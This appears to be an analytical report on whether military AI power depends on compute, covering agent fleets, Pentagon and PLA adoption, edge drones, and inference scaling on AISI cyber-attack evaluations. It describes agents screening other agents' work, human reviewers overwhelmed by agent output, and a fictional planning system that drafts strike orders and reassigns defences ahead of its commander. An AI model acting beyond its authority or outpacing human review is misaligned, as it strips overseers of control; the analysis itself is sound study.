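*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, makes a related proposal. Its measure multiplies the useful output that a country's models and chips produce per watt by the electrical power supplied to them. The group estimates that combining the AI chips in people's own computers with those in data centres would add 30% to 40% to usable American inference capacity without new construction. But this estimate is for single questions to a chatbot, and agents that work for hours on long texts would be much harder to run on laptops.

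A national total also leaves out how quickly a government could claim the capacity in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues argued that a great advantage in decentralised computing would not help a country much in a crisis against an adversary that had integrated its computing better with its military and intelligence services. They therefore proposed a companion metric, Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time from a political decision to use computing for a national purpose until that capacity is online.

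In a crisis that lasts weeks, a government can only reassign chips that already exist, because new data centres take too long to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that a data centre takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and about 22 in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries they studied.

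A hypothetical example shows how much the delay can matter. State A has 10 million chips and can claim 2 million of them, but this takes 100 days because it must negotiate with many owners and move their customers elsewhere. State B has 2 million chips and can claim 1 million of them in ten days, because it drew up the contracts and tested the software in peacetime. Both states receive the chips at a steady rate and run the same model, with ten agents per chip. Excluding any agents the two armed forces already had, the fleets grow as follows.

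| Days after the decision | State A's agents | State B's agents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.4 million | 7 million |
| 14 | 2.8 million | 10 million |
| 28 | 5.6 million | 10 million |
| 50 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 100 | 20 million | 10 million |

State B has a fifth of State A's chips but five times as many agents after a week. State A matches State B's fleet on day 50 and ends with twice as many agents. If every agent works from the moment it comes online, State A's total work does not overtake State B's until about day 95. These comparisons hold for any number of agents per chip, as long as it is the same for both states.

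State A can remove the disadvantage by preparing to mobilise faster. If it cut its mobilisation time from 100 days to 20, it would add chips as fast as State B and continue after State B stopped. That might be cheaper than buying more chips, at least for a country that already has many.

A similar argument applies to training. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that chips in both the United States and China are divided among separate companies, and puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%. It reasons that China could catch up with the United States, or even lead, by better concentrating its chips in one project. American chips may be easier to gather than this suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement with one company could mobilise a great deal.

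### Networks of planning and intelligence agents

The military case for large fleets comes mostly from people who want AI agents to do the work of headquarters staff. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) opens with an imagined night in an American operations centre. A logistics agent notices that prices of iron, copper and coal resemble those before Japan's attack on Port Arthur in 1904, and alerts an intelligence agent and a planning agent. The intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive, but the planning agent disagrees and activates reserve agents to test scenarios. About three minutes after the first alert, the evidence grows stronger and the system warns the human planners.

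In their proposal, intelligence, planning and logistics agents would argue with one another overnight and give officers a list of suggested changes to the war plan in the morning. They expected that the first country to do this would gain an "overwhelmingly decisive" advantage. Two of the three authors are executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Pentagon, and in the article they acknowledged their commercial interest.

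Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes the company's products. One system searches streams of sensor data for anomalies and redirects sensors towards them. Another writes possible plans and tests them in simulations, thousands at a time. The paper compares the result to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each move by the other. Humans would be "on the loop", setting goals and supervising but not approving every step.

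Fleet size matters here because many agents can be needed to check one warning, and every plan needs many simulations. The paper does not estimate how many agents a command would need. It also describes the main constraint on the Pentagon as cultural and organisational, which fits badly with the view that chips are decisive.

Interest in such networks extends beyond one vendor. An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends using AI agents to plan a war along several lines in parallel, and *Beyond Linear Planning*, in a Marine Corps University journal, calls systems of many agents a radical change in how staffs plan campaigns. Both are proposals, and neither reports a trial in which a larger fleet beat a smaller one.

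### The CSIS study of AI-assisted staffs

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the most detailed attempt to compare designs. Modern headquarters still have separate sections for functions such as intelligence, operations and logistics, an arrangement that goes back to Napoleon's army. Jensen and Strohmeyer used AI models to design three replacements.

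In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a few officers and gets its own agent, and the agents pass information to one another. In the Relational Staff, several clusters of agents each produce a complete plan, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, chooses between them. In the Adaptive Staff, a small team works through a planning agent, while other agents test the plans against events and send back corrections.

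The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and a library of more than 200 texts, including American and Chinese military doctrine. They asked the models how each staff would perform against three campaigns by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces: a blockade (typically of Taiwan), a wave of long-range strikes and an amphibious landing. Experienced officers then discussed the models' answers in three workshops of about ten people each. The models also scored the staff designs.

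| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Long-range strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer concluded that the Adaptive Staff was the best design overall, although the Relational Staff won the landing scenario. They reported an overall average of 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, but its scenario scores average 4.23, which is still the highest average of any design.

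Jensen and Strohmeyer reported that "Tempo beats mass," meaning that small staffs with constant feedback produced more usable options faster than large traditional ones. The evidence for this is weak. The appendix gives scores only for the three AI designs, with no traditional staff for comparison, and the method they describe does not include timing any staff at work. AI models drafted the designs and graded them, and Jensen and Strohmeyer called the results illustrative. They disclosed that the Pentagon's AI office paid for the study. Strohmeyer worked for Scale AI.

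Even taken at face value, the finding is about the size of human headquarters, which is what the study means by "mass". It supports replacing officers with agents but does not show whether a thousand agents would do better than a hundred. Compute matters for the Adaptive Staff, whose agents might play thousands or even millions of wargames to find a good plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer doubted that the Pentagon had enough computing power for this even in peacetime. They could not cite an estimate of how much it has or how much it would need, so they asked for a study of both.

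### Finding work for the agents and checking it

The main objection to the fleet view is that ten times as many agents are worth ten times as much only if they have useful work to do and someone or something can check it. Pruet and colleagues conceded a related point in February 2026. They estimated that the more than five million AI chips in the United States could generate several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain, but said that output on that scale was not yet enough to change the foundations of national power, because either AI was not capable enough or people had not found the right methods.

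Checking is the easier half of the problem to quantify. Suppose a headquarters has 50 officers who each spend eight hours a day reviewing agents' reports, at ten minutes a report, so that together they can review 2,400 a day. If 1,000 agents write 2,400 reports a day, the officers can read them all. If the fleet grows to 10,000 agents writing at the same rate, nine-tenths of its 24,000 daily reports go unread, and the headquarters gets no more checked intelligence than before.

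A fictional scenario in Military Strategy Magazine describes a commander who can't keep up with her planning system. It has already drafted strike orders, reassigned air defences and filled in a notice to NATO, and she has only a moment to decide whether this is prudent planning or a "digital coup". Human headquarters have had a milder form of this problem for years. Jensen wrote in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) that as staffs grew to handle more information, each addition brought less benefit and made coordination harder. He was arguing for agents, but a very large fleet of them could have the same problem.

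Supporters reply that the extra agents in a fleet ten times larger can do different work. Heim argues that they would spread across the whole economy, where demand for cognitive labour is far greater than in any military headquarters, while Somala argues that they would do AI research. Both replies are reasonable for a contest that lasts years, but they are less useful to a commander who needs an advantage within a month.

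Proponents of this view answer that agents can do much of the checking. Jensen and colleagues proposed automated tools that would monitor the other agents under human supervision. In the Relational Staff, one cluster of agents can criticize another cluster's plan before the commander sees it. In the example above, agents could screen the 24,000 reports and pass the best 2,400 to the officers. That would be a real gain, though probably much less than a tenfold one.

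Screening works less well when the screening agents make the same errors as the agents they check, as copies of one model often will. A person also still has to review the results. Jensen and Strohmeyer warned that officers who do not understand how an AI system reached its conclusion will either trust it blindly or ignore it. They expected skilled switchers to be so few that the PLA would try to kill or blackmail them. By June 2026 even Scale AI was urging the Pentagon to find out where AI does and does not add value in planning.

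The case for the largest fleet is strongest for work that a machine can check easily. An agent that claims to have found a way into a computer system can try it on a test copy, where it either works or fails. With checks like that, a commander can use a very large fleet and look only at the successes. A plan for defending a beach has no such test, because simulations depend on assumptions about the enemy that nobody can confirm until the landing begins.

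## The view that armed forces are short of something else

The arguments for the best model and for the largest fleet both assume that armed forces can use whatever their data centres produce. Some officers, officials and former officials doubt this. They argue that armed forces adopt new tools too slowly, lose their connections in battle or run short of supplies, and that more computing in distant data centres would not fix these problems. Some add that most military uses of AI need little compute.

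If this view is right, a defence ministry should spend additional money on training people and equipping units before it buys more data-centre chips. Limits on chip exports would also do little to weaken the armies they target.

### Slow adoption

Richard Danzig's image of a guest at a feast with a jaw wired shut sums up the adoption argument. He gave a longer version in July 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. The Pentagon already knows that AI matters, he said, but it needs "to get out of bed". He blamed the way the institution works. Few senior people understand AI in depth. No service is devoted mainly to computer networks, so budgets and promotions favour ships, aircraft and land forces. Many of the civilians at Cyber Command come from the National Security Agency (NSA) and return after two or three years. Unlike a company, the Navy has no domestic competitor that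 could replace it if it fails to adapt.

Danzig thinks leads in AI are short because competitors catch up quickly. A short lead can still be critical if the leader knows how to use it. The first state with a model that finds software flaws can repair its own systems, or plant hidden access in an opponent's, before the opponent is ready, but it gains nothing from being first if it leaves the model idle for six months.

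He also said that the government mostly runs existing models rather than creating them, and that this takes notably less compute. That is true of one analyst asking questions but much less true of a million people using agents, and by 2026 American agencies were short of chips to run models.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, argued in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that the advantage goes to whoever fields new methods and open-weight models fastest, because both spread within months. His best example is a four-year programme in which the Army sends some of its academically strongest officers to study machine learning. They return having missed the assignments that lead to promotion. The Army promotes them less often than other officers, and buying chips would not keep them in the Army.

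Dotterrer still counts compute, along with talent and organisation, among the things that decide who fields AI first, because adapting a general model to logistics or target recognition takes many experiments and running it takes chips every day. He mainly complains that too little of the computing is where the troops are.

The Pentagon has accepted much of this criticism. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically under-deployed AI. Under its January 2026 strategy, the department is to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the strategy left how to do this to later guidance, although it did create a board that can waive many internal rules on testing, contracts and hiring.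 The Navy has since approved its own strategy, which The Decoder interprets as treating slow adoption as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that don't quite do what their users intend.

In the first year, adding models took longer than the 30-day rule allows. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials were already planning to add Grok in January. Grok and ChatGPT joined at the end of August, in ChatGPT's case after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). This isn't quite a fair test of the rule, because bringing in a new supplier is harder than updating a model from an existing one. The department also spent part of the year removing a supplier, Anthropic. After a dispute over the terms of use, it planned to move all its classified AI work to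 other companies' models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). More chips would probably not have made adding or removing suppliers much faster.

### Computing where the connection fails

A model in a distant data centre is useful only while the link to it works. According to an essay in The Cipher Brief, most military AI systems need the internet, and in a war the enemy would quickly cut the connection. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* reports that both sides in Ukraine already jam radio and satellite links, and that a large headquarters' signals give away its position.

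The proposed remedy is edge computing, which means running models on the vehicle, weapon or field server itself. A radar that classifies incoming drones on board keeps working when the link goes down. It also avoids the delay of sending a signal to and from a data centre, and it transmits less, so the enemy has less to detect. CSIS's article recommends making decisions centrally where the network holds and locally where it doesn't.

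Today's best models are largely unavailable on devices in the field because Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all need a connection to the cloud. Defense One (2026) called that connection unreliable for troops and unusable for future autonomous weapons. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon limits the company to cloud access, which its head of national security presented as a safeguard. Putting a frontier model on the front line would therefore require a new contract as well as new hardware.

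### A drone that steers itself

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes the best-documented case of AI at the edge, a cheap Ukrainian attack drone. A human pilot flies the drone by radio and picks a target on the video screen. Before the drone comes within range of Russian jamming, the pilot hands control to software on board, which has marked the patch of pixels that shows the target. In each new video frame, the software scores the possible patches by how likely each is to be the same object, selects the best one and steers towards it. Jamming the radio no longer helps the defender, because the drone is no longer controlled by radio.

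Expensive weapons have had this technique, called pixel-lock, since the 1970s, but it has become cheaper. The American start-up Auterion supplied its Skynode software to the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone, which could then mass-produce drones that carry it.

Recognizing images in video takes little computing power. A compact model needs on the order of 10 billion operations per frame, or 300 billion a second at 30 frames a second. Small commercial AI modules, such as those in Nvidia's Jetson line, perform tens of trillions of operations a second, and one rated at 40 trillion has more than a hundred times the capacity needed.

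American export rules classify chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A module that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, while Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has about 16,000. The October 2023 rules covered most data-centre chips from a TPP of 4,800, and some with high performance for their size from 1,600, so the module is far below both thresholds. Recent phones contain processors about as fast as the module, so a rule strict enough to cover it would have to cover phones too.

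Training is not much of an obstacle either. Large training runs produce general models, but a drone maker can adapt one with far more modest equipment. Grossman and Goldman think good data is the scarcer input in warfare, since the internet has plenty of computer code but very little high-quality battlefield data.

Still, pixel-lock is a simple form of autonomy, in which a person chooses the target and the software only has to keep tracking it. Drones that search an area together and divide up targets need more on-board computing, and directing a whole swarm in plain language requires a language model running somewhere. The drone case shows that data-centre chip rules have failed to restrict one important weapon, but they may still restrict others.

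### Tasks that need a data centre

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a similar distinction in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026). He writes that combining feeds from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions require advanced compute, while several uses of computer vision do not.

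The table gives a rough calculation of how wide the gap is. The agent uses the hypothetical model from earlier, with 200 billion active parameters. The last row assumes that a spy agency uses the same model to read 100 million intercepted messages a day, at 500 tokens each.

| Task | Operations per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A drone follows a target in its own video | 0.3 trillion | a small module on board |
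| One planning or hacking agent writes 50 tokens a second | 20 trillion | a quarter to half of an H100's time |
| Agents read all the intercepted messages once | 230,000 trillion | about 700 to 1,500 H100s |

The first two rows differ even more in memory than in arithmetic. At 4 bits each, the agent's 200 billion parameters take up 100 gigabytes. A small drone module typically has less than a tenth of that, so the agent can't run on the drone, even slowly.

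The figure in the last row grows in proportion to what the agency collects, and it covers only a single reading, with no follow-up questions. An agency can reduce it greatly by having a small model discard the dull messages first. Combining data also brings large gains without a large model. In 2007, before modern language models existed, the NSA began combining intercepts, satellite images and reports from raids in Iraq. Grossman and Goldman report that this cut the time information took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or even minutes.

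It is less clear whether a shortage of compute limits cyber operations. Grossman and Goldman note that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software flaws that made Anthropic's Mythos famous, and they conclude that a good enough model in the right system matters more than the latest model. But attackers usually need to chain several flaws together and benefit from making many attempts at once, so a state with a modest model and few chips would probably do better with drones than with hacking.

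### What the PLA asks for

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has applied the argument from small needs to China. He said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, because of security worries, and that China doesn't need Nvidia's chips or American technology to build its military. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since Nvidia wants to sell to China. His statement also covers both what the PLA is willing to use and what it needs, and there is much better evidence about the first.

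The best public evidence comes from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They and their colleagues at CSET analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over about three years. The documents are quite specific about what military units want suppliers to provide, but they don't show what was delivered, and units presumably don't publish requests they want to keep secret.

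Units requested commercial language models by name, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key facts, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another document described a control system for groups of unmanned vehicles that would use DeepSeek. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models and whose functions included "intelligent attack". Another request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

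Hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 were also for American hardware. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China, for research using a DeepSeek model and an Alibaba model. The research was on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. A request that July was for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips to run simulations. A year earlier, a unit had sought 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier able to offer Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips.

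These requests contradict Huang's first claim. Parts of the PLA asked for American chips by model number. Bresnick reports that Trump's nominee to head the NSA told Congress the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them. But many of the documents do require Chinese technology, and Beijing has been pressing its AI companies to run their models on Chinese chips, so Huang may turn out to be right about the trend.

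His second claim is better supported, because the known orders are small. By the method used earlier for fleets, sixteen H100s could run perhaps 100 to 200 agents with a model of 70 billion parameters, the size of the DeepSeek model in the request. That is plenty for a laboratory, but the same chips would need roughly 600 to 1,300 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The supercomputer order is harder to interpret. Its 10 million core hours equal about 1,140 cores running for a year. Ordinary server processors have dozens of cores each, so the order would occupy only twenty or so of them, but it would be a large purchase if "core" meant a whole AI chip.

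The requests are still small when added together. If there were 500 of them for sixteen chips each, they would total 8,000 chips, between a tenth and a fifth of what that one training run would occupy for three months. The average order size is only a guess, and McFaul and Bresnick warn that their data are not enough to assess the scale on which the PLA uses American chips. The data also don't support comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI. Secret purchases, cloud access through intermediaries and computing at state research institutes could all be much larger than the requests.

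The PLA also benefits from American chips that it never handles. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, which were trained on Nvidia hardware. A unit that runs them on a few Chinese processors gets the benefit of a large training run without paying for it. McFaul and Bresnick therefore argue that slowing China's civilian laboratories would also slow its army. Their argument seems right, if incomplete, and it means that small chip orders are weak evidence that the PLA doesn't benefit from large amounts of compute.

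### Staff work and Maven

American forces publish more about their use of AI than the PLA does, and their number of users has risen quickly. About 80,000 people in the Pentagon used generative AI before GenAI.mil opened. By June 2026 the platform had 1.5 million users, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that officials told a conference in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two figures probably measure different things, but both are large for a platform less than a year old.

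Pentagon staff can build agents too, using a tool that is open to all personnel and, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, requires no coding experience. Within five weeks they had made 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Popular ones drafted reports on lessons learned and estimates of what an operation would require. All of the agents worked on unclassified networks, and a person was supposed to review the drafts.

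Most of the Pentagon's hundred thousand agents were idle at any given moment. Staff started an agent about 180,000 times a week. If every session had kept an agent writing for a full hour, and all the sessions had fallen within a 40-hour working week, about 4,500 agents would have been running at once. On Epoch AI's range of three to 118 agents per Blackwell chip, that would take between about 40 and 1,500 chips. The Pentagon could run its whole experiment on a small part of one commercial data centre, so chips did not limit this kind of work in the spring of 2026.

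That could change quickly, because adoption creates demand for compute. If each of the half-million daily users kept one agent busy throughout the working day, the Pentagon would need between about 4,000 and 170,000 Blackwell chips. So a compute shortage may still come once adoption succeeds.

The main system for combat is Maven, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence and sensor data and speed up the choice of targets. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026, and the number rose above 100,000 after the war with Iran began at the end of February. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026,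 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

It is unclear how much Maven helped, because nobody has published a comparison with a similar campaign fought without it, and the Pentagon has not explained exactly how AI contributed to finding targets. Much of the gain may come from putting many sources on one screen, which depends more on careful software and patient negotiation over data than on chips. Stanley himself said the armed forces were good at tactical uses but not at the supply chains behind them. He wondered whether they could sustain that rate of strikes for months, and more AI agents would not by themselves build the missiles needed to do so.

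One strike in the campaign has raised the question of how well people check what such systems propose. Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

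If the press accounts are right, the failure lay in an old target file and in the review before the strike. A lack of people probably wasn't the cause. Newsweek put the pace at more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If an officer needs half an hour to compare a target with recent images, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or about sixty officers on eight-hour shifts. A real review may take several times longer, but the American military could still staff it. AI agents could also do part of the comparison, which would require compute. But first, someone would have to make the check mandatory and allow its result to stop a strike.

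### The shortage on secret networks

The claim that armies aren't short of data-centre chips fails most clearly in American intelligence work. In the spring of 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to a New York Times report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to approve the money, so the administration was also redirecting $800 million to get some capacity sooner.

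The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell hardware, which needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The secret networks of the CIA and the NSA had too little of this hardware, so officers there could not test or use those models. The agencies run their secret work in data centres that are physically separate from commercial ones and follow stricter rules, and a cloud company can't quickly convert an ordinary building for this use. The agencies had the money but still faced a long wait. They could do some of the work on unclassified networks, but that risked exposing what they were looking for.

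The shortage influenced which model the NSA used. Because Anthropic's Mythos also runs on the previous generation of chips, the White House chief of staff allowed the agency to keep using it, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The armed forces describe the same problem. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told the September conference that compute was "one of our biggest challenges" and that the department can't use commercial data centres to train a model on secret data. He wants Congress to pay for government-owned data centres, and for computing in the regions where American forces might fight and in containers near the front. Stanley said that putting AI into everything scared him, mainly because "we don't have the capacity". He proposed using smaller models for simpler jobs, which would reduce the cost of inference.

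The intelligence agencies' account of a shortage rests on the concrete claim that their staff could not run particular models, though officials asking for money have reason to stress a shortage. The agencies lacked recent chips in secure buildings, even though the country has more than five million AI chips. They had not set aside enough money in earlier years, and Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, sees money as the weak point of the wider strategy too. A failure to plan, which is close to what Danzig complains about, therefore caused the shortage, but the agencies did lack deployment compute.

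The $9 billion requested also suggests how much compute the agencies expect to need. If a Blackwell chip with its share of building, power and cooling costs $60,000, an assumption that may be low for secure sites, the money would pay for 150,000 chips. On Epoch AI's range, those chips could run between 450,000 and 18 million agents. Outsiders can't tell how much of that capacity the agencies would use, and official information may be getting scarcer. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to share as much with the public as it used to.

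A shortage of compute therefore already limits American work on secret networks. It does not limit drones, and it did not limit ordinary staff work in its first months. Whether it limits the PLA is much less clear. Bresnick writes only that a lack of advanced hardware "may" constrain the PLA's plans. He notes that many of its requests are for small sums with short deadlines, which suggests that it is still experimenting, and armies at that stage rarely run out of chips.

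However, the PLA wants AI to fuse battlefield data, support commanders and predict an opponent's moves, and those tasks need data centres. Bresnick thinks it wants this partly because Chinese strategists distrust its inexperienced officers. If the trials succeed and the PLA extends them to whole commands, sixteen chips at a time will not be enough. It would then have to take capacity from Chinese companies that are also short of good chips. If the PLA keeps publishing its procurement notices, a series of much larger cloud orders might appear in them.

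## Whether many weaker agents can match fewer stronger ones

If the PLA starts to order computing on a large scale, it will probably run models somewhat weaker than the best American ones. How much that matters depends on whether a side with weaker agents can do as well by running more of them or by letting each one work longer.

A simple model of repeated attempts shows when it can. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the attempts don't influence one another, and someone can tell cheaply whether an attempt has worked. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so:

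**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

An agent that succeeds half the time needs 5 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time needs 29, and one that succeeds 2% of the time needs 149. A state whose agents succeed 10% of the time can therefore match a rival whose agents succeed 50% of the time if it has about six times as many of them. If its agents succeed only 2% of the time, ten times as many would give it 50 attempts to the rival's 5, but only a 64% chance of at least one success. It would need about thirty times as many to match the rival, and no number would be enough if its agents could never succeed.

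Heim put the American advantage in compute at roughly tenfold, though his chart suggested about sixfold, so an advantage in the number of agents on this scale can make up for a moderate gap in quality but not a large one. The United States now has both better models and more chips, so it doesn't need to trade one for the other. The tradeoff would matter if each country had one of these advantages, for instance if China gave its army a much larger share of its chips.

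The model also shows how much it helps when each step is easy to check. In the twenty-step operation described earlier, an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the operation about 1% of the time. If a commander can see only the final result, it takes 259 full runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If the agent can test each step and try it up to four times before moving on, a single run succeeds 97% of the time and takes about 25 attempts at individual steps.

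### When repeated attempts stop helping

Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, compared one long attempt at a task with ten attempts a tenth as long. It counted the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the single attempt solved 42% of the questions and the ten short ones solved 61%. If the ten attempts had succeeded or failed independently, with a 42% chance of success each, they would have solved over 99%. The short attempts were presumably weaker, but even a 20% chance each would have given 89%.

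This is probably because the 42% average combines questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong, and repetition helps little with either. Shared weaknesses limit what a fleet can do. If every copy fails on the same 30% of an enemy's networks, a thousand copies still get into no more than 70%. Running several different models should raise that limit, although models trained on similar text, or on one another's outputs, probably share some weaknesses too.

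If checking is poor, adding agents produces more approved plans without making them more reliable. Suppose agents write 1,000 plans, of which 20 are good, and a checker approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. The commander receives 116 approved plans, of which 18 are good. Ten times as many agents would produce 1,160 approved plans, of which 180 are good, so the share of good ones would stay at about 16%. A checker that wrongly approved only 1% of the bad plans would raise that share to about 65%.

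AI models are still unreliable at checking work that has no simple test. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, and asked models which version was sounder. The best models chose correctly for 78% to 79% of the pairs, where a pair counted as correct only if the model was right whichever version came first. In many of the errors, the models favoured designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional, even where that feature was the flaw. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs valid, so the scores probably understate the models' ability somewhat.

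Ebadian and colleagues also tested whether more computing could make up for poor judgement. Every model they tried did better when it thought for longer, with smaller gains at the top of the range. But Anthropic's Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings, and the researchers concluded that more compute "does not seem to substitute for model quality". Any method that produces many answers and keeps the best depends on this kind of judgement, so a better model improves the results both by writing better candidates and by choosing better among them.

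Every model became less accurate, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when the researchers had it score each design from 0 to 100 without seeing the other version. Opus 5 was still the best, but it gave the sound design the higher score only about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A headquarters would usually have to judge plans this way, because it wouldn't have a corrected version to compare with a flawed one. In the comparisons, models often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight, and some repeated the flawed design's own justification as evidence. Copies of one model probably share such habits, so a headquarters that asked a hundred of them to vote on a plan would mostly get the same opinion from each.

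Some decisions allow no second try, and in others each failure carries a risk. An agent that fails to break into a live network may alert the defenders, who then close the way in. Suppose the defenders notice one failed attempt in ten. If the attacker can continue until it succeeds or they notice, its chance of success is:

**p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × 0.1)**

That comes to 91% for agents that succeed half the time, 53% for those that succeed 10% of the time and 17% for those that succeed 2% of the time. Adding more agents cannot raise these limits. An attacker with many possible targets is better off, because a failure against one won't necessarily warn the others.

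### What more tokens buy

A state with spare chips can also let each agent work for longer. AISI and the security company Irregular tested this on hacking tasks in closed environments and reported the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). They allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than evaluators usually do. Each doubling of the allowance raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the allowance rose from 10 million to 50 million.

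Because each doubling brings the same gain, each further gain costs twice as much as the last. Still, an attempt with the full allowance cost AISI only about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the 149 attempts in the earlier example would cost around $1,500. Every government has enough compute to attack a single target that way. The size of a state's fleet limits how many targets it can pursue at once, and how soon.

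Irregular also proposed tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high when agents get few tokens, because they rarely finish, and falls as the token limit rises. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or met a problem they can't solve. A commander with a fixed number of chips would do better to stop agents near the limit where this cost is lowest and start new ones.

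AISI's longest test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. A 59% gain would have brought the oldest model only to 2.7 steps, so ten times the compute helped much less than eighteen months of better models.

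Later tests of The Last Ones show both ends of the range. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of five more recent models stopped improving well short of the end, however many tokens it had, apparently because it couldn't do the next steps at all. That is as close as real tests come to p = 0, and a survey of the field, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), describes the same plateau on any test where every task is too hard. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest of the five, levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. But model quality wasn't enough by itself, since according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with an allowance below 30 million tokens.

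Extra tokens helped less in some other fields. McFadyen and colleagues raised allowances from the usual published levels to between 5 million and 30 million tokens. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, but by about one point or less on a medical test and on two software tests where the usual allowance was already generous. AISI suggests that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Military planning offers even less feedback than medicine, so extra tokens may help little there.

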